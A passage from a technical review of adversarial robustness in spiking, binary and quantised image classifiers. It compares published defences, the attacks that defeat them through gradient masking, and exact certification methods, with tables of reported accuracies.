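ε² · [largest ‖W_P‖² among the patterns the attacker can reach]

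Larger margins put fewer patterns within reach, which can lower the maximum but never raise it. Jiang and colleagues call the bound approximate, but its more basic fault is that it leaves out jumps between patterns. The bound suits ReLU neurons, whose output varies with their input while they are active. A spike is always 1, so once the pattern is fixed, the output is constant, W_P is zero, and all the change comes from those jumps. For example, if a neuron fires when a pixel reaches 0.5 and the pixel is at 0.49, a budget of 0.02 is enough to change the output from 0 to 1, yet the bound is zero. Larger margins still leave fewer patterns reachable, but neither paper proves how much robustness this adds.

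### A penalty and a noisy neuron

Wang and colleagues' method, Threshold Guarding Optimization (TGO), adds a penalty to the training loss for each neuron and time step:

max(0, δ − |V − V_th|)

The penalty is zero when a neuron's membrane potential is more than δ from the firing threshold, and it grows steadily as the potential approaches the threshold. Its weight rises from zero during training, because a large weight at the start stopped the network from learning well. The penalty reduced the number of neurons near the threshold by about 40%. The rest stay there because moving them away would increase the classification loss.

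For those neurons, the method adds Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.4 to the potential, which makes firing probabilistic. If an attacker raises a neuron's potential from 0.98 to 1.03, the neuron switches from silent to firing without noise. With noise, its chance of firing rises only from about 49% to 52%.

Noise makes neurons that were already safe more sensitive to perturbations. At a potential of 0.5, the same shift has no effect on a noiseless neuron, but it raises a noisy neuron's chance of firing from about 21% to 24%. Wang and colleagues' formula shows that more noise reduces a neuron's sensitivity only within one standard deviation of the threshold, and increases it further out. Noise therefore makes changes near the threshold smaller, but the neuron no longer erases small shifts exactly.

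They tested the method at a perturbation budget of 8/255 on two networks, VGG-11 and WRN-16. Adversarial training used two-step PGD at only 2/255, and the regularised version also penalised how much layers amplify a change in their input. Each table cell gives accuracy without TGO, then with it.

| Dataset and network | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
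| CIFAR-10, WRN-16 | Ordinary | 93.32% / 88.79% | 14.05% / 51.40% | 0.00% / 6.14% | 0.00% / 0.45% |
| | Adversarial | 91.32% / 88.16% | 39.14% / 63.03% | 17.45% / 35.01% | 12.93% / 20.11% |
| | Regularised adversarial | 91.44% / 87.33% | 42.02% / 69.16% | 19.81% / 47.69% | 14.18% / 33.13% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-16 | Ordinary | 73.46% / 69.04% | 6.36% / 23.90% | 0.00% / 1.84% | 0.00% / 0.35% |
| | Adversarial | 68.57% / 64.49% | 21.18% / 41.99% | 9.22% / 22.75% | 6.72% / 12.91% |
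| | Regularised adversarial | 67.59% / 64.22% | 25.07% / 40.35% | 11.41% / 20.93% | 8.35% / 10.77% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-11 | Ordinary | 71.42% / 69.47% | 5.92% / 17.20% | 0.07% / 1.33% | 0.02% / 0.42% |
| | Adversarial | 66.27% / 65.93% | 17.20% / 24.16% | 9.62% / 10.12% | 7.52% / 6.59% |
| | Regularised adversarial | 67.76% / 65.64% | 20.87% / 33.84% | 9.34% / 14.59% | 6.90% / 8.90% |

Without adversarial training, the method's large gains under FGSM almost disappear under 40-step PGD. When the two are combined, most gains remain but shrink as the attack takes more steps. On CIFAR-10 images re-recorded with an event camera, which registers changes in brightness, adding the method to adversarial training raised accuracy under 50-step PGD from 44.2% to 46.2%.

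Wang and colleagues also tested the two parts separately, using VGG-11 on CIFAR-100 with regularised adversarial training. Under 40-step PGD, the strongest attack in that test, the baseline scored 6.9%, the penalty alone 6.2%, the noise alone 9.1% and both together 9.3%. Against this attack, moving potentials away from the threshold did not help by itself, and nearly all of the gain came from the noise.

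Wang and colleagues report attacks that average gradients over the noise only for the adversarially trained WRN-16 on CIFAR-100, using two stronger variants of PGD and three noise draws. After 40 attack steps, their method scored 7.40% and 7.53% against the two variants, while a rival method without noise scored 7.33% and 7.20%. They report no attacks with different surrogate gradients, so the noisy network's other scores may be too high.

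### Penalising the overlap with the surrogate gradient

Jiang and colleagues use no noise. They penalise the share of potentials in the range where the surrogate gradient is non-zero. They model the potentials of each channel (the neurons that share a filter) as a normal distribution with mean μ, measured from the threshold, and standard deviation σ. The penalty averages the overlap

Ω = Φ((μ + γ)/σ) − Φ((μ − γ)/σ)

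over all channels, time steps and layers except the last. They attacked the networks with seven-step PGD at 8/255, computing gradients in two ways: through every time step with a surrogate gradient, or through each neuron's average firing rate. These are the CIFAR-10 results without the penalty and then with it:

| Network and training | Clean | Attack through time steps | Attack through firing rates |
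|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, ordinary | 92.45% / 90.62% | 0.87% / 17.18% | 7.82% / 25.52% |
| VGG-11, adversarial | 91.08% / 90.34% | 20.63% / 28.94% | 35.74% / 43.12% |
| WRN-16, ordinary | 93.46% / 92.22% | 0.02% / 8.44% | 0.17% / 8.03% |
| WRN-16, adversarial | 91.15% / 91.34% | 19.93% / 38.11% | 34.44% / 46.91% |

For three of the four defended networks, the choice of gradient changed the score by 8 to 14 points. An attacker could try both gradients on each image, so the true accuracy is no higher than the lower score. Jiang and colleagues also tried three other surrogate functions, but they appear to have trained a new network with each one instead of attacking the same network with all of them.

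They checked for gradient masking and found none. PGD did more damage than FGSM, and white-box attacks did more damage than adversarial images transferred from another network. Accuracy also fell to the level of random guessing as the perturbation budget grew, although an attacker with an unlimited budget should be able to reduce it to zero. Their "non-gradient attacks" were random noise, which is not optimised to cause misclassification.

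### How the penalties differ from bump regularisers

Like the bump regularisers of Bakiskan and colleagues, both penalties discourage activations near a threshold, but neither establishes a gap of 2ε. The designer sets TGO's margin δ, which is not tied to the attack budget.

The spiking penalties also act on the potential instead of a normalised activation, so training can lower them by scaling up the weighted sums. If μ = 0 and γ = 1, raising σ from 1 to 2 by scaling reduces the overlap from 68% to 38% without making any neuron safer. Jiang and colleagues found that training with their penalty increased the spread of the potentials and lowered their mean. Lowering the mean can add real margin because it moves potentials away from the threshold without enlarging the shift a perturbation causes.

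In the two layers that Jiang and colleagues plotted, the potentials stayed close to a normal distribution, which has no gap, throughout training. The penalty left fewer potentials near the threshold but did not split the potentials into the separate clusters that a polarised distribution requires.

### Random rounding of the input

*Controllable Stochastic Quantization Encoding for Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks* applies stochastic quantisation to the image instead of changing the neurons, with a new random draw for every pixel at each of eight time steps. The quantisation levels are the multiples of 1/N. With N = 1, each pixel becomes a random series of zeros and ones, a scheme called Poisson encoding. With N = 255, an 8-bit image is unchanged.

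The variance of each draw is at most 1/(4N²). Averaged over eight steps, the noise in a pixel therefore has a standard deviation of at most 0.088 for N = 2 and 0.022 for N = 8. The first figure is nearly three times the budget of 8/255, and the second is below it.

The results for an ordinarily trained VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 follow the amount of noise:

| Encoding | Clean | PGD, 50 steps, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
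| Poisson (N = 1) | 81.67% | 14.66% |
| Random rounding, N = 2 | 87.36% | 6.36% |
| Direct, no rounding | 90.85% | 0.00% |

Raising N from 2 to 8 (from three levels to nine) reduced accuracy to nearly zero under every attack. The paper reports a gain of about five points in clean accuracy, but its table shows only 3.5 points between N = 2 and no rounding. If the rounding had erased perturbations, nine levels could have kept some protection, because a perturbation of this size can change the rounded value in only half of the brightness range. The collapse suggests that the noise provided the protection.

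The evaluation used several surrogate gradients and both ways of computing gradients, and reported results for the strongest attack, with no mention of averaging over the random encodings. With regularised adversarial training and N = 2, WRN-16 scored 33.71% under ten-step PGD but 48.43% under ten steps of APGD, a usually stronger version that adjusts its step size according to whether the loss improves. Without random rounding, APGD was slightly stronger than PGD. Random encodings make changes in the loss an unreliable guide for setting the step size, so an attack that averaged over many encodings might lower these scores.

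### Stronger attacks on spiking networks

Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, warn that evaluators commonly attack a spiking network with the surrogate gradient used to train it, which can give "a false sense of security". They repeat each attack with surrogate gradients of several shapes and widths, and count an image as misclassified if any attempt succeeds. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, a rate-based PGD attack at 4/255 reduced one of their networks to 15.7% accuracy, while PGD with the set of surrogate gradients reduced it to 9.2%.

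The choice of surrogate gradient matters especially for networks trained with a threshold penalty. The penalty pushes membrane potentials to values where a narrow surrogate gradient is zero but a wider one may still be non-zero. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) adapts the surrogate gradient to the membrane potential. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues report testing their defences against this kind of attack.

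The study of random rounding includes a retest of TGO with several surrogate gradients. Its WRN-16 networks, trained with TGO on clean images and given unrounded input, scored as follows on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Attack | Reported by Wang and colleagues | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.79% | 89.00% |
| FGSM from a random start | 71.38% | 0.18% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 6.14% | 0.18% |
| PGD, 40 steps (50 in the retest) | 0.45% | 0.00% |

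The retest used newly trained networks with eight time steps instead of four, and it is unclear whether they included the noisy neurons. But these differences are unlikely to explain the whole drop, because undefended networks also fell, from 31.21% to 0.00%, under FGSM from a random start. The retest did not cover TGO combined with adversarial training, where Wang and colleagues reported their best results.

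Schmolli and colleagues instead obtained more robust spiking networks by adversarially training an ordinary network, removing 90% of its weights, converting it into a spiking network and fine-tuning that on attacked images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the converted network was 26.1% accurate under ten-step PGD with the set of surrogate gradients, compared with 11.9% for a similar spiking network adversarially trained from scratch. Its accuracy was higher, at 36.3%, after 5,000 queries of Square Attack, which uses no gradients, so this test gave no evidence that the gradient attacks had missed easy errors.

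Training the original network against perturbations of 8/255 instead of 2/255 raised the converted network's accuracy under attack to 40.0%, with 83.2% on clean images. These results are close to those of ordinary adversarially trained networks from 2017 and required no penalty to keep potentials away from the threshold.

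## Why attacks can fail against step functions without the network being robust

An attack that follows gradients can fail because no harmful perturbation exists within the budget, or because the gradient does not lead to one. The two cases look the same in a table of scores. Step functions can mislead an attack in three ways:

- The exact derivative of a step is zero almost everywhere, so plain FGSM or PGD leaves the image unchanged.
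- A substitute function provides a usable gradient, but that gradient can point in the wrong direction.
- Heavily quantised networks often produce very large class scores, which make the gradient of the loss vanish before it reaches any step.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on their gradients being useless to an attacker. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

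### A substitute that points the wrong way

Suppose a pixel with value x = 0.5 feeds two neurons. The output f₁ is 1 if x is at least 0.45, and f₂ is 1 if x is at least 0.9. Otherwise each is 0. The network's margin, the true class's score minus the other class's, is

m = 2f₁ − 3f₂ − 1

On the clean pixel, m = 1, so the answer is correct. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can lower the pixel to 0.4, which sets f₁ to 0 and m to −1, so the network's answer becomes wrong.

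An attack that replaces both steps with the identity misses this. It gives each neuron a slope of 1, so the margin appears to have a slope of 2 − 3 = −1, and the attack raises the pixel to 0.6, where neither neuron's output has changed. The computed slope is the same everywhere, so more iterations do not help. Even a restart that begins below 0.45 moves away from the answer.

A smooth staircase that is steep only near the thresholds gives f₁ a large slope and f₂ almost none, so the attack lowers the pixel and succeeds. If the staircase is too steep, its slope at 0.5 is also close to zero. The best substitute therefore depends on the network, and even the best one tried may be poor. Against the sparse ternary code, perturbations transferred from a copy did far more damage than those computed with either substitute.

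### Thermometer encoding

With ten levels, thermometer encoding writes a pixel value of 0.66 as six ones followed by four zeros, because the value exceeds the thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6. An attacker limited to the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 cannot change this pixel's code. But 56% of the brightness range lies within 8/255 of one of the nine thresholds inside it, so if pixel values were evenly spread, an attacker could change the codes of most pixels.

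The designers attacked the defence with a method that searches over codes instead of pixel values, and reported 50% accuracy without adversarial training and 80% with it. In another of their tests, images perturbed to attack an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced the 80% network's accuracy to 67%. An attacker with full knowledge could have used those images too, so the 80% figure was too high.

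Athalye and colleagues used gradient substitution, with a ramp in place of entry k of an l-level code:

min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

The ramp has slope 1 for every threshold below the pixel's value and slope 0 for every threshold above it. It is a crude substitute for the step function, since its gradient carries no information about the thresholds a pixel could cross if its value increased, but it was enough for the attack to succeed.

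| CIFAR-10, budget 0.031 | Designers' attack | Gradient substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

Adversarial training without the encoding scored 47% in the same study, so the encoding made the network less robust. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the weak attack used in training, which the network learned to resist without becoming able to resist a stronger one.

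### k-winners-take-all and mixed-precision ensembles

By 2020 nearly every paper proposing a defence included an attack designed for it, compared with about a third in 2018. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues nevertheless reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences they selected from three leading conferences (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020). Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

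One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, replaces the ReLU. It keeps the k largest outputs of a layer at their exact values and sets the rest to zero, the same selection rule that the sparse ternary encoder applies to each patch. For example, with k = 2 and outputs of 0.90, 0.52, 0.50 and 0.10, the layer keeps the first two. If an attacker raises the third output from 0.50 to 0.53, the layer keeps that one instead of the second, which drops from 0.52 to 0. The layer has a gradient, but the gradient describes only the current set of winners, which a tiny change to the image can alter. The designers intended this to disrupt gradient-based attacks.

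RobustBench lists a k-winners-take-all network at 18.50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Thirty restarts of the gradient-free Square Attack and one more gradient attack cut this to 7.40%. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the robust accuracy of another network with the same activation, an adversarially trained ResNet-18, to 0.16%.

Tramèr and colleagues also broke *EMPIR* (2020), a mixed-precision ensemble. It combines low-precision networks, which the paper describes as more robust, with full-precision ones, which are more accurate on clean images. The paper reports higher accuracy under all four white-box attacks it tried. Tramèr and colleagues put the ensemble among the defences that fail when an attacker targets the important components and chooses a better search method. According to Gupta and Ajanthan's *Improved Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (2022),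 a small change to the attack's loss function was enough to break it. Their own work also undermines the premise that low-precision networks are more robust.

### How large scores make the gradient vanish

A classifier's raw class scores are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities p, and the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the true class's probability. Its gradient with respect to the image is

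∇ₓL = (p − y) · J

where y is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and J contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels. If the network gives the true class a probability of almost 1, every entry of p − y is almost 0. The gradient then vanishes even if J is large.

Binary networks can easily produce large logits. If a final layer adds 512 products, each −1 or +1, its logits can range from −512 to 512.

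Take a network with two classes and logits of 60 and −60, where the first class is correct. The difference g between the logits is 120. Suppose g rises by 900 per unit of one pixel and falls by 600 per unit of another. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can lower the first pixel and raise the second, which changes g to

120 − 90 − 60 = −30

so the network's answer is wrong. To find this perturbation, however, an attack needs the gradient, and the wrong class's probability is

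1/(1 + e¹²⁰) ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁵³

The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores this probability as 0. Both entries of p − y are then exactly 0, so the gradient for each pixel is also 0, and FGSM and PGD do nothing.

Multiplying both logits by a constant β > 0, called temperature scaling, leaves the larger one larger, so it never changes the network's answer. It does change the probabilities:

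| | Original logits | Logits multiplied by 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 60 and −60 | 1.5 and −1.5 |
| Probability of the wrong class | 0 (after rounding) | 0.047 |
| Gradient for the two pixels | 0 and 0 | −1.07 and 0.71 |
| Effect of FGSM | None | Lowers the first pixel and raises the second |

The attack uses scaled logits only to compute the gradient, and the original network still classifies the result.

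FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so with two classes, scaling the logits by β does not affect the attack unless the gradient rounds to zero. With more classes, β can also change the gradient's direction. A small β weights all the wrong classes about equally, while a large β puts most of the weight on the wrong class with the highest logit.

A value of β that is too small fails as well, because β multiplies J in the gradient. Gupta and Ajanthan's simpler method sets β to the inverse of the average singular value of J. It then lowers β if the true class would still have a probability above 99%. For d classes whose largest and smallest logits differ by γ, this second condition holds whenever

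β < ln(99(d − 1))/γ

In the example, the limit is 4.6/120, or about 0.038. Their other method searches for the β that makes the gradient most sensitive to small changes in the image.

Scaling the Jacobian J by β does not help when step functions make it zero, because the product is still zero. An attack on a network with binary activations therefore also needs a substitute for the steps that has nonzero derivatives.

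### Binary networks under scaled attacks

Gupta and Ajanthan attacked CIFAR-10 networks with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, with and without scaling. The scaled attack used one starting point.

| Network | Clean | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 20 starts | Scaled PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 94.46% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 93.18% | 26.98% | 17.91% | 0.00% |
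| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 87.67% | 8.57% | 1.94% | 0.03% |
| VGG-16, full precision | 93.31% | 0.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 91.53% | 47.32% | 38.49% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 89.69% | 78.01% | 59.26% | 0.01% |

Without scaling, the fully binary VGG-16 appears more robust than any network on RobustBench, and its accuracy under attack is still 59% even with 20 starting points. The networks with only binary weights also look robust, although their activations are not rounded, so their apparent robustness must come from the scores and not from step functions.

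After adversarial training, scaling made little difference. It reduced the accuracy of a full-precision ResNet-18 from 48.73% to 47.17%. Of three versions with binary weights, all less robust than the full-precision network, one lost about two points and the others lost less than one point each. A fixed β of 0.1, chosen without looking at the network, made PGD much weaker and left the full-precision network with 61.27% accuracy. An evaluator therefore has to fit the scale to the network.

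Some binary networks do not mask gradients. Binary networks for ImageNet usually keep the first and last layers at full precision and add a scaling factor to each layer. Gupta and Ajanthan found that ordinary PGD succeeded on every image against such networks.

### Attacks designed for full precision

Networks on small devices often use 8-bit numbers, which round much less coarsely than ternary activations. *Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) argues that such networks seem robust because evaluators attack them with methods developed for full-precision networks.

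The attack needs only the target network's predicted labels. An ordinary full-precision surrogate was trained to imitate the labels that the target, an 8-bit CIFAR-10 network, gave to 50,000 images. The surrogate agreed with the target on about 83% of images. PGD at 8/255 was then run on the surrogate, and the perturbed images were passed to the target.

The first three rows of the table come from an earlier study by Costa and Pinto, which Huckelberry and colleagues use for comparison. Each cell gives accuracy before and after the attack.

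| Attack | 8-bit network | Full-precision network |
|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 87.5% / 87.5% | 88.3% / 24.7% |
| Square Attack, ℓ∞ | 87.5% / 82.3% | 88.3% / 6.1% |
| Boundary Attack | 87.5% / 6.5% | 88.3% / 7.7% |
| PGD on a surrogate | 85.3% / 38.0% | 84.8% / 40.2% |

The 8-bit network looks far more robust than the other under ZOO and Square Attack, which rely on class scores, but the two networks are almost equally vulnerable to the surrogate attack. Boundary Attack, which uses only labels, also breaks both, though its perturbations were larger on the 8-bit network (0.08 versus 0.01). The perturbation sizes differ between rows, so the table can't be used to rank the attacks.

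Huckelberry and colleagues conclude that their attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantised hardware. The figures support a narrower claim, since the same images did nearly as much damage to the full-precision network. The two networks differ in how well the other attacks work. The surrogate attack was also much weaker on the task of detecting whether an image contains a person, where it lowered accuracy by at most 12.7 points. Square Attack with an ℓ2 limit lowered it by only 26.4 points, even with access to the network's confidence scores and larger changes to the images.

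### Checks that expose gradient masking

These failures suggest four checks. Bakiskan and colleagues carried out only part of this list for the polarising front end:

| Check | Sign of masking | Polarising front end |
|---|---|---|
| Several substitute functions | Accuracy depends heavily on the choice | Done; the identity was the most damaging |
| Transfer from an undefended copy | Transferred images do more damage than the white-box attack | Not reported |
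| Gradient-free attacks | They succeed where gradient attacks fail | Not reported |
| Very large budgets | Accuracy does not fall to 0% | Bakiskan and colleagues plot accuracy against the budget but do not discuss whether it reaches 0% |

An undefended copy helps because its gradients are informative.

On MNIST, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every digit into the same grey square, and the network can give that square only one label. True robust accuracy is therefore at most about 11%, the share of the most common digit in the test set. If an attack at this budget leaves accuracy higher than that, it has missed perturbations that exist. With a budget of 1, the attacker can replace the image completely, so true robust accuracy is zero unless the network gives every image the same label.

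Athalye and colleagues list two further warning signs, which are one-step attacks beating many-step attacks and random sampling finding adversarial images where gradient-based attacks find none. The front end does not show the first sign, since its accuracy fell from FGSM to BIM to PGD. They also recommend running several attacks on every image and counting the image as an error if any attack succeeds. If two attacks each break 40% of the images, and half of the images broken by one are also broken by the other, robust accuracy is at most 40%, although measuring with either attack alone would give 60%.

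Passing a check does not rule out gradient masking. Gupta and Ajanthan's ResNet-18 with binary weights and activations kept 21.45% accuracy under Square Attack and 8.57% under ordinary PGD. The gradients looked reliable by that comparison, but scaled PGD reduced accuracy to 0.03%. On their binary ResNet-18 networks, accuracy also fell normally as the perturbation budget grew, and only the tests with more steps and those with transferred images revealed the problem. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the published warning signs as a sufficient test, and that some defences hide gradients without showing those signs.

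Automated tools can help with routine screening. *Auto-ART* (2026) flagged 11 of 12 set-ups known to mask gradients, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is 64% to 100%. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automatic procedure can replace an attack designed for the specific defence. A formal proof avoids this problem because it does not depend on finding the worst perturbation.

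### The leading networks on RobustBench

AutoAttack combines two versions of APGD with Square Attack and FAB, which looks for the nearest decision boundary. One version of APGD uses the ordinary loss, and the other uses a loss that does not depend on the overall size of the logits. The second loss addresses the problem of large logits, but not always fully. APGD with that loss left Gupta and Ajanthan's ResNet-18 with binary weights and activations at 6.32% accuracy, while scaled PGD reduced it to 0.03%.

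RobustBench therefore also lists the lowest accuracy that anyone has found for each network. In April 2026 the two figures differed noticeably for several CIFAR-10 entries:

| Network | AutoAttack | Lowest known | Attack that lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | APGD with gradient substitution |
| MeanSparse, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08% | 68.94% | APGD with gradient substitution |
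| Network with a neural ODE block | 71.28% | 64.20% | Transfer from the network it was built on |
| k-winners-take-all, DenseNet-121 | 18.50% | 7.40% | Square Attack with 30 restarts, and APGD |

When models are ranked by the lowest robust accuracy known for each, an adversarially trained WideResNet-94-16 comes first, with 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. Its training included 300 million synthetic images. None of the ten highest-ranked models uses quantised activations.

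The closest case is MeanSparse, an operation added to a network that has already been adversarially trained. It replaces a neuron's value with that neuron's average when the two are close, and leaves other values unchanged. Like a quantised activation, it is flat over a range of inputs, but outside that range it passes on every change. Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse appeared to improve both networks in the table. After gradient substitution, both MeanSparse versions scored below the original networks, which score 73.71% and 71.07%. The 75.28% that Bunzel gives for the most robust CIFAR-10 network is the MeanSparse score before substitution.

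On ImageNet, MeanSparse also has the highest AutoAttack score of the 30 networks in Bunzel's survey. The 30 average 46.69% at 4/255. The leading entries are two large image networks, Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* lists MeanSparse versions of both. None of these networks quantises its activations either. Gradient substitution might lower the MeanSparse scores on ImageNet too.

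The absence of quantised networks from the top of the RobustBench leaderboard is weak evidence against them, because RobustBench excludes networks that have zero gradients or make random choices when classifying an image. It would exclude the sparse ternary code with dropout on both grounds.

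## Certificates for whole networks with quantised activations

Proposition 1 proves robustness for images whose activations all stay out of the danger zones, but few real images are likely to meet that condition. Other images can also be proved robust by showing that the correct class keeps the highest score for every level that the exposed neurons might output. Chen and colleagues did this for rounded pixels by checking every reachable code one by one, but at the usual MNIST budget nearly every image had too many codes to check. Larger budgets need methods that handle many codes at once.

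### Interval bounds on ternary neurons

The cheapest method follows a lower and an upper limit for each number in the network. If input j of a neuron lies between μⱼ − rⱼ and μⱼ + rⱼ, the weighted sum lies between

w·μ − Σ|wⱼ|rⱼ and w·μ + Σ|wⱼ|rⱼ

In the first layer every rⱼ is at most ε, so the sum can change by at most ε‖w‖₁ in either direction. The normalised activation z is the sum divided by ‖w‖₁, so it can change by at most ε. A ternary activation never falls when its input rises, so we only need to apply it to the lower and upper limits of z. If both limits give the same level, the neuron outputs that level for every permitted perturbation. If the levels differ, the neuron may output any level from the lower to the upper one, and the next layer takes that range as its input.

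As an example, take two pixels, a budget of 0.1 and two ternary neurons with thresholds at −0.3 and 0.3:

z_A = (x₁ + x₂)/2 and z_B = (x₁ − x₂)/2

Let the margin be m = 2f_A − 2f_B + 1, the true class's score minus the other class's. The network is correct whenever m is positive.

| | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels x₁ and x₂ | 0.8 and 0.3 | 0.6 and 0.12 |
| Range of z_A | 0.45 to 0.65 | 0.26 to 0.46 |
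| Possible levels of A | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Range of z_B | 0.15 to 0.35 | 0.14 to 0.34 |
| Possible levels of B | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Lowest margin | 2 − 2 + 1 = 1 | 0 − 2 + 1 = −1 |
| Result | Certificate | No certificate |

The first image gets a certificate even though neuron B is in a danger zone. The second image gets no certificate, although no attack on it can succeed. Its margin turns negative only if A drops to 0 and B rises to 1, and the attacker would have to lower the second pixel by more than 0.12 to do both. Interval bounds don't capture this because they are computed as if the attacker could choose a separate perturbation for each neuron.

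Splitting the box of perturbed images at x₁ = 0.6 certifies the prediction. Where x₁ is between 0.5 and 0.6, z_B is at most 0.29, so B stays at 0. Where x₁ is between 0.6 and 0.7, z_A is at least 0.31, so A stays at 1. The lowest margin is 1 in both halves, which together cover every permitted perturbation.

*Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) builds a complete procedure from such cuts. If the bounds don't prove a box robust, the procedure uses PGD to search the box for an adversarial image. If PGD finds none, the procedure cuts the box across its widest side and repeats these steps on each half. It always ends with a proof or an adversarial image, because a box contains only finitely many images with whole-number pixel values.

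A finite number of cuts can still take far too long. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so cutting each pixel's range once would give 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. With a limit of 20 seconds per image, cutting reduced the share of undecided Fashion-MNIST images only from 19.23% to 18.51%.

### Turning a binary network into a logical formula

A logical solver can rule out large groups of cases without checking each one. In *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017) translate a network with binary weights and activations into an exactly equivalent Boolean formula.

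One of their examples is a neuron with weights 1 and −1 that outputs +1 when x₁ − x₂ is at least about −1.27. Both inputs are −1 or +1, so the difference can only be −2, 0 or 2, and rounding the threshold up to −1 does not change the output. The condition fails only when x₁ = −1 and x₂ = +1, so the neuron outputs +1 if x₁ is +1 or x₂ is −1. Larger neurons can be rewritten in the same way, with an output of +1 if at least D of a list of statements are true.

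The complete formula combines these counts with the conditions that no pixel changes by more than the budget and that the network's answer is wrong. A SAT solver searches for values that make this formula true. It either finds a solution, which is an adversarial image, or proves that none exists, and that proof is a certificate.

For networks with five fully connected layers, the formulas had about 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses on average. Narodytska and colleagues gave the solver 300 seconds for each of 200 correctly classified images. They kept the formulas manageable by rounding every pixel to two levels first, which cost less than one point of clean accuracy. Their fastest method dealt with the first layer separately and excluded groups of first-layer outputs that could not lead to an error. On MNIST digits with photographic backgrounds it gave these results:

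| Budget, in steps of an 8-bit pixel | Certified | Adversarial image found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 138 | 53 | 9 |
| 3 | 21 | 98 | 81 |
| 5 | 4 | 112 | 84 |

The largest of these budgets is about a fifteenth of the usual one for MNIST. They solved up to 30% fewer images when they used integer linear constraints instead of logical ones.

Exact verification can take exponential time in the worst case, and the example neuron helps to explain why. It computes a logical OR of two statements, and a neuron with three inputs can compute an OR of three. Suppose a layer of such neurons feeds a final neuron that turns on only if all of them are on, and every pixel is close enough to its threshold for the attacker to set it either way. Deciding whether the attacker can turn on the final neuron is then equivalent to deciding whether a logical formula has a solution, which is the standard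 example of an NP-complete problem. But if only m neurons in a binary first layer are in danger zones, that layer has at most 2ᵐ possible outputs, so polarised activations would reduce the computation needed for proofs even where they do not erase the perturbation.

### Networks that a solver can check quickly

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, changed both the solver and the networks. Their solver handles counts directly. If a neuron is on when at most b of its n statements are true, the solver can set its output to 0 once b + 1 of them are known to be true, even if others are still unknown.

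A small b therefore settles neurons early, so they added a training penalty on every b above 5. On a convolutional MNIST network, with a budget of 0.3, the penalty lowered the average b from 148.3 to 2.7 and the average solving time on 40 images from 2,443 seconds to 0.005. Clean accuracy fell from 98.88% to 96.26%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the same penalty reduced clean accuracy much more, from 53.91% to 35.17%.

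Removing weights helped too, as long as no layer kept too many. Spreading the zero weights evenly between layers, while keeping their overall share about the same, cut the average time on a smaller MNIST network from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds.

The table compares their larger binary networks with real-valued ReLU networks from an earlier study by Xiao and colleagues. All were adversarially trained. The real-valued figures are for a smaller design because Xiao and colleagues checked their larger one on only 1,000 images.

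| Dataset and budget | Activations | Clean | PGD | Exact | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Binary | 97.46% | 95.47% | 91.68% | 0.11 s |
| | Real-valued | 98.68% | 95.13% | 94.33% | 5.5 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Binary | 96.36% | 87.90% | 77.59% | 0.12 s |
| | Real-valued | 97.33% | 92.05% | 80.68% | 7.1 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Binary | 47.35% | 38.22% | 30.49% | 0.18 s |
| | Real-valued | 61.12% | 49.92% | 45.93% | 66 s |
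| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Binary | 35.00% | 26.41% | 22.55% | 0.18 s |
| | Real-valued | 40.45% | 26.78% | 20.27% | 61 s |

For the binary networks, solving took less than 0.01 seconds per image, and writing out the formula took the rest of the time. The solver decided every image for these networks, so their exact figures are their true robust accuracies on the test set. For the real-valued networks, up to 2.5% of images timed out and count as failures.

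Jia and Rinard call the accuracy comparable in most cases. That is fair for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the binary network is slightly ahead, but at 2/255 it is 15 points behind. On MNIST at 0.3, it is also 14 points behind when both networks use the small design. A network that recognises only 35% of clean photographs has limited use, even if a solver can check it quickly.

### What rounding the input does for the proof

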